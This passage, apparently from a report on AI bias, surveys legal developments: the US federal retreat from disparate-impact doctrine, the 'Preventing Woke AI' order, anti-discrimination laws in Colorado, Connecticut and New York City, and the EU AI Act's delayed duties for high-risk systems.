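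### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government now opposes disparate impact, the doctrine on which much of Mobley's case depends. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact in employment law is unconstitutional.

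The Justice Department's main reason for concluding that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution is that an employer who can be sued over unequal results has an incentive to hire by race until the results are equal. Under its narrower reading of the law, an employer can justify a test by showing that it is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the gap in results and identify an alternative that works equally well with less disparity (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*).

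Lawyers and economists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) point out that the memo doesn't bind courts and can't stop private lawsuits or state enforcement. They see it as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Some of the economists had already noticed fewer new clients asking for broad audits of their employment practices.

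An employer can reduce a gap between groups without quotas by choosing a test that predicts performance better, though the worry about quotas is reasonable. With software, an equally good alternative with a smaller gap may well exist, as Rodolfa and colleagues found in public programmes. But a rejected applicant doesn't have the models and data that the researchers used to find such alternatives.

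On December 8, 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports raised serious constitutional concerns and that some companies had misused the data to favour certain groups. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" (NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026)). According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission also voted that day to withdraw the four-fifths rule. The statute still allows disparate impact claims, so courts would have to judge gaps between groups without an official benchmark.

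### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed a separate order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, about the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into the models' answers. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done. Guidance from December 2025 directs agencies to ask vendors for documents about how they built and tested a model.

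The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the order would push companies to abandon work that makes models less biased and more accurate. Critics also object that officials could use a term as vague as "neutral" to favour their own views. The Gemini example supports the government's concern about accuracy, but it doesn't show how to test for neutrality. A ban on intentional bias would not cover most of the gaps described in this report, including the rankings of lives by race, because developers don't seem to have intended them. Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the order.

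### Colorado, Connecticut and New York City

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law appears to replace the reasonable care standard with notices, explanations and a chance of human review after an unfavourable decision, starting in January 2027, although *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes it as keeping that standard. Trump had singled out the original law in a December 2025 order against state AI rules, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal ones.

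Connecticut's law is narrower and partly in force. Since October 1, 2026, employers there can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying an automated tool made the decision. Mills reports that the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but that such testing doesn't guarantee protection. Starting in October 2027, employers must tell applicants more about these tools.

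New York City has required independent annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must publish each group's selection rate and its ratio to the highest group's rate, a comparison similar to the one in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, which is the subject of the largest group of claims against Workday.

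Few employers seem to comply. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. A state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Complaints had also gone to the wrong offices. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

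### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places more duties on developers before anyone complains. High-risk uses under the Act include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and emergency triage. Developers of such systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases. They must also keep records, test accuracy, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. The Act doesn't choose among the competing fairness measures or set a numerical limit on gaps between groups.

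Checking for bias usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, but EU privacy law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. A bank that wants to know whether its credit model rejects more applicants of Moroccan descent may process data on ethnicity if this is strictly necessary for that purpose and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, wouldn't be enough. The bank must restrict access to the data, may not share it with other organisations, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The exception covers only the use of the data, so it doesn't authorise the bank to apply a lower approval threshold to one ethnic group.

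The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because technical standards were not ready, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on new dates. The duties would start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The same package extends the exception for sensitive data to systems that are not high-risk. Until the duties apply, Europeans must rely mainly on older equality and privacy laws, which prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

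### Whose safety counts

Most of these rules were written for decisions such as hiring and lending, and they restrict the reasons for treating people differently. They give little guidance on how to trade one person's safety for another's when the reason is lawful. A hospital in the EU will have to check its triage software for ethnic bias, but the AI Act doesn't specify whether the last bed should go to the patient most likely to die without it or to the one who would gain the most years of life. Either policy could pass a bias test and still produce very different outcomes for old and young patients.

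The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate legislation and excludes military systems entirely. Germany has an unusually direct ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics, but even that ban does not settle whether the number of victims should count. Discrimination law generally does not cover a car that puts a cyclist at greater risk to save its passenger time, because cyclists are not a protected group.
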